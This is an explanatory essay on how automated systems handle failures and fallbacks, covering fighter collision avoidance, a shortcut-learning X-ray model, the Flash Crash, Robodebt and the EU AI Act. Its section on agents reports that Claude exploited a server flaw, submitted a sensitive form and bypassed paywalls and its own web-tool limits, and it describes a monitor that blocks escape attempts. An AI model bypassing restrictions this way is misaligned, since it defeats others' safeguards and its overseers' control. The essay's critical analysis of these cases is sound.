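The system waits until the last moment at which it can still recover the aircraft, because fighter pilots often have good reason to fly low. The National Guard reports that the developers of such systems had three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding unnecessary activations was the biggest challenge. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, but they delayed the car's braking until it was too late to avoid the pedestrian.

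Air Combat Command reports that the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 activations under similar conditions. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company benefits from a high count, but Popular Science quotes the Air Force Safety Center as crediting the system in two cases where the pilot had passed out and so could not have been a reliable fallback, whatever the training or warning. The system activated at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the recovery.

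The override works regardless of what caused the dive, so it could protect an aircraft flown by a learned model just as well. But the ground is unusually easy to guard against because it stays still and is already mapped. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, notes that the system relies on satellite positioning and a terrain database. A tall mast built last month might be missing from that database. An airliner's landing is much harder to protect this way, because the aircraft has to reach the ground and a sudden climb could take it into other traffic.

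### A model that recognised the hospital

In medicine, using an AI system at a second hospital may be enough to expose it to unfamiliar conditions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used more than 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from those two places and from Indiana University.

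The network's AUROC was 0.931 at the two institutions that supplied its training data and 0.815 in Indiana. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The reason was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network could identify which institution an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly because hospitals mark and process their X-rays differently. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 without any information about their lungs. The network could therefore do well by identifying the hospital, but this didn't help with X-rays from Indiana.

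It was easy to foresee that a hospital elsewhere might use the model, but the shortcut the model had learned was a surprise. Tests on more X-rays from the original hospitals would not have revealed it. Models have improved greatly since 2018, but a better model can learn the same shortcut if its training data contain it.

Zech and colleagues found a significant loss of accuracy in only three of their five comparisons between hospitals, so a buyer can't assume that a model will get worse at a new hospital. Before anyone relies on the model, the hospital should test it on the hospital's own past scans, for which doctors already know the diagnosis. It should repeat the test when it changes its equipment.

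The fallback is a clinician, who usually has time to read the scan properly, but she can judge it less accurately if it reaches her with a wrong suggestion from the AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

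A model that declines to assess a scan should therefore pass it on without its best guess. This does not help with scans on which the model is confidently wrong, because they still come with a suggestion that can mislead even an expert.

### A market that had to stop

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in a joint report that September.

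An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This made sense as long as high volume meant plenty of buyers. But fast trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand, so it sold faster as the market got worse.

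Many other firms had programs that stopped trading when prices moved abnormally. Stopping was a reasonable safe state for each firm, but when many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left, and a few traded for a penny. The case supports Leveson's criticism that accidents can arise from parts that each work as designed. No firm could have found the problem by testing only its own program.

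The protection that worked was outside all of these programs. The futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which was long enough for buying interest to return, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

Regulators then extended the use of such pauses. Under current American rules, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These limits apply whatever the cause of the price move, and they halted the market four times in March 2020 during the panic over COVID-19.

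A badly designed trading pause can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that investors had reason to sell before a halt locked them in. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the scheme. In the United States on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses made it hard to value funds whose underlying shares weren't trading.

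A trading pause also harms some people, such as someone who needs to sell shares that day to meet a debt. But it applies equally to buyers and sellers and soon ends, so a market comes much closer to having a neutral safe state than a lender or a benefits office does.

### People who fit no category

When a system can't judge an applicant for a loan, a job or a benefit, it can approve, refuse or wait. Any of these can hurt someone, even waiting, which looks as safe as parking the car. A family waiting for its benefit may miss a rent payment, and an employer will fill the vacancy while the unusual application sits in a queue.

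The best choice depends on how one weighs the two errors. Let q be the probability that an applicant deserves approval, W the harm of wrongly refusing and P the harm of wrongly approving. Approval does less expected harm if

q × W > (1 − q) × P, or q > P / (P + W)

If leaving an eligible family without money does four times as much harm as paying an ineligible one, a benefits office should pay whenever the chance of eligibility exceeds 20%. A bank that loses ten times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one will want a chance of repayment above about 91%, because the harm to a wrongly refused applicant doesn't appear in its accounts.

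In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the institution's default put the burden of proof on the individual. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A woman who claimed benefits while out of work for half the year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half, would have been treated as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so she would have appeared to owe money. The government demanded repayment unless people could disprove the debt, which often required payslips from years before. A federal court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

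Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and officials knew that casual workers have uneven incomes. A learned model with the same default would have been no safer. The system would have been more robust if it had raised a debt only when someone had evidence of what the person earned each fortnight.

Errors can also fall on particular groups because those groups are rare in the data. Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 ordinary borrowers and 200 recent immigrants, and 7% of each group failed to repay. The 95% margin of error is under 0.2 percentage points for the ordinary borrowers but about 3.5 points for the immigrants, so the immigrants' true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 10.5%. A bank that refuses any group whose rate might exceed 9% would lend to the ordinary borrowers and turn away the immigrants, although both groups repaid at the same rate.

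In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, largely because their credit histories contain less information. A better model can do little to make up for missing information. A bank could instead make small loans to some of these applicants, which would limit its losses and show how they repay. Similarly, a benefits office could pay a claimant provisionally while a caseworker checks the claim.

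To find out whether errors fall on one group, an institution has to know who belongs to it, which may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, widens the permission to use such data to detect and correct bias. It mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of where bias can exclude people. The institution may use sensitive data only if other data would be inadequate for the purpose, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected. For systems outside the high-risk category, the regulation allows this check but doesn't require it.

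### Agents that meet an obstacle

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, running commands and filling in forms. Eventually it will run into an obstacle that nobody mentioned, like a fee, a login page or a limit on one of its tools.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

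In most of these cases the model kept performing when conditions changed, which some definitions would call robust. The behaviour was still unacceptable, because the obstacle was often a deliberate protection. An agent that gets around a paywall is defeating someone else's safeguard, unlike a car that steers around a fallen tree as it should. Greater ability can therefore make an agent less safe unless its developers also teach it when to stop.

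A useful rule would let the agent try another approach when something is broken, such as a dead link, but make it ask before bypassing a restriction or doing something it can't undo. Some cases are harder to classify. A site that returns an error after 100 requests may be overloaded, or its owner may have set a limit.

An agent also has to leave data in a usable state when it stops. If it is moving 500 customer records and deletes each original as it goes, stopping halfway leaves the company with two incomplete databases. If it copies all the records, checks them and only then deletes the originals, it can stop at any point before the deletion without losing anything.

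An agent usually has far more time than a car, because it can wait until the next morning for a user to answer a question. But a form takes effect as soon as the agent submits it. Gutfraind and Bier recommend strategies based on detection only where there is enough time to intervene, so a monitor has to check such an action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a monitor for attempts to escape a test environment, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

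False alarms are disruptive if every alarm ends the task. With one false alarm per 1,000 actions, a task of 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of ending because of a false alarm. At one per 100,000, the chance would be 1%. A developer can reduce these interruptions by monitoring only risky actions or by removing the risk altogether. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the second approach by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

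### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust throughout their lifecycle and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

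Article 15 counts a fallback as a way to achieve robustness, whereas safety engineers often treat the two as separate layers. A provider could therefore try to comply by pairing a fragile model with a good fallback. That may be reasonable for a machine that can switch itself off. However, if a loan model's fallback is to refuse every applicant it doesn't recognise, this approach would protect the bank but not the applicants.

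The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning while in use to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. A bank creates such a loop if its model learns only from the applicants it approved. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, and is meant to inform the work on technical standards and on the European Commission's guidelines.

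Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026. The table shows when Article 15 applies under the amended Act. The National Law Review lists hiring and credit assessment among the uses in the first row.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit assessment and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
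| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Aircraft | Not directly, but new aviation rules must take its requirements into account |

The exemption for older systems creates an incentive not to improve them. A bank can avoid Article 15 indefinitely by leaving its 2026 loan model alone, but may have to comply if it redesigns the model to handle unusual applicants better. Share-trading programs and general-purpose agents are not on the high-risk list, although an agent that an employer uses to select job applicants would be covered.

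The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a principle on robustness, security and safety in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Under the principle, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions", without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principle isn't legally binding and sets no threshold, but the phrase "other adverse conditions" extends it beyond uses a developer could foresee.
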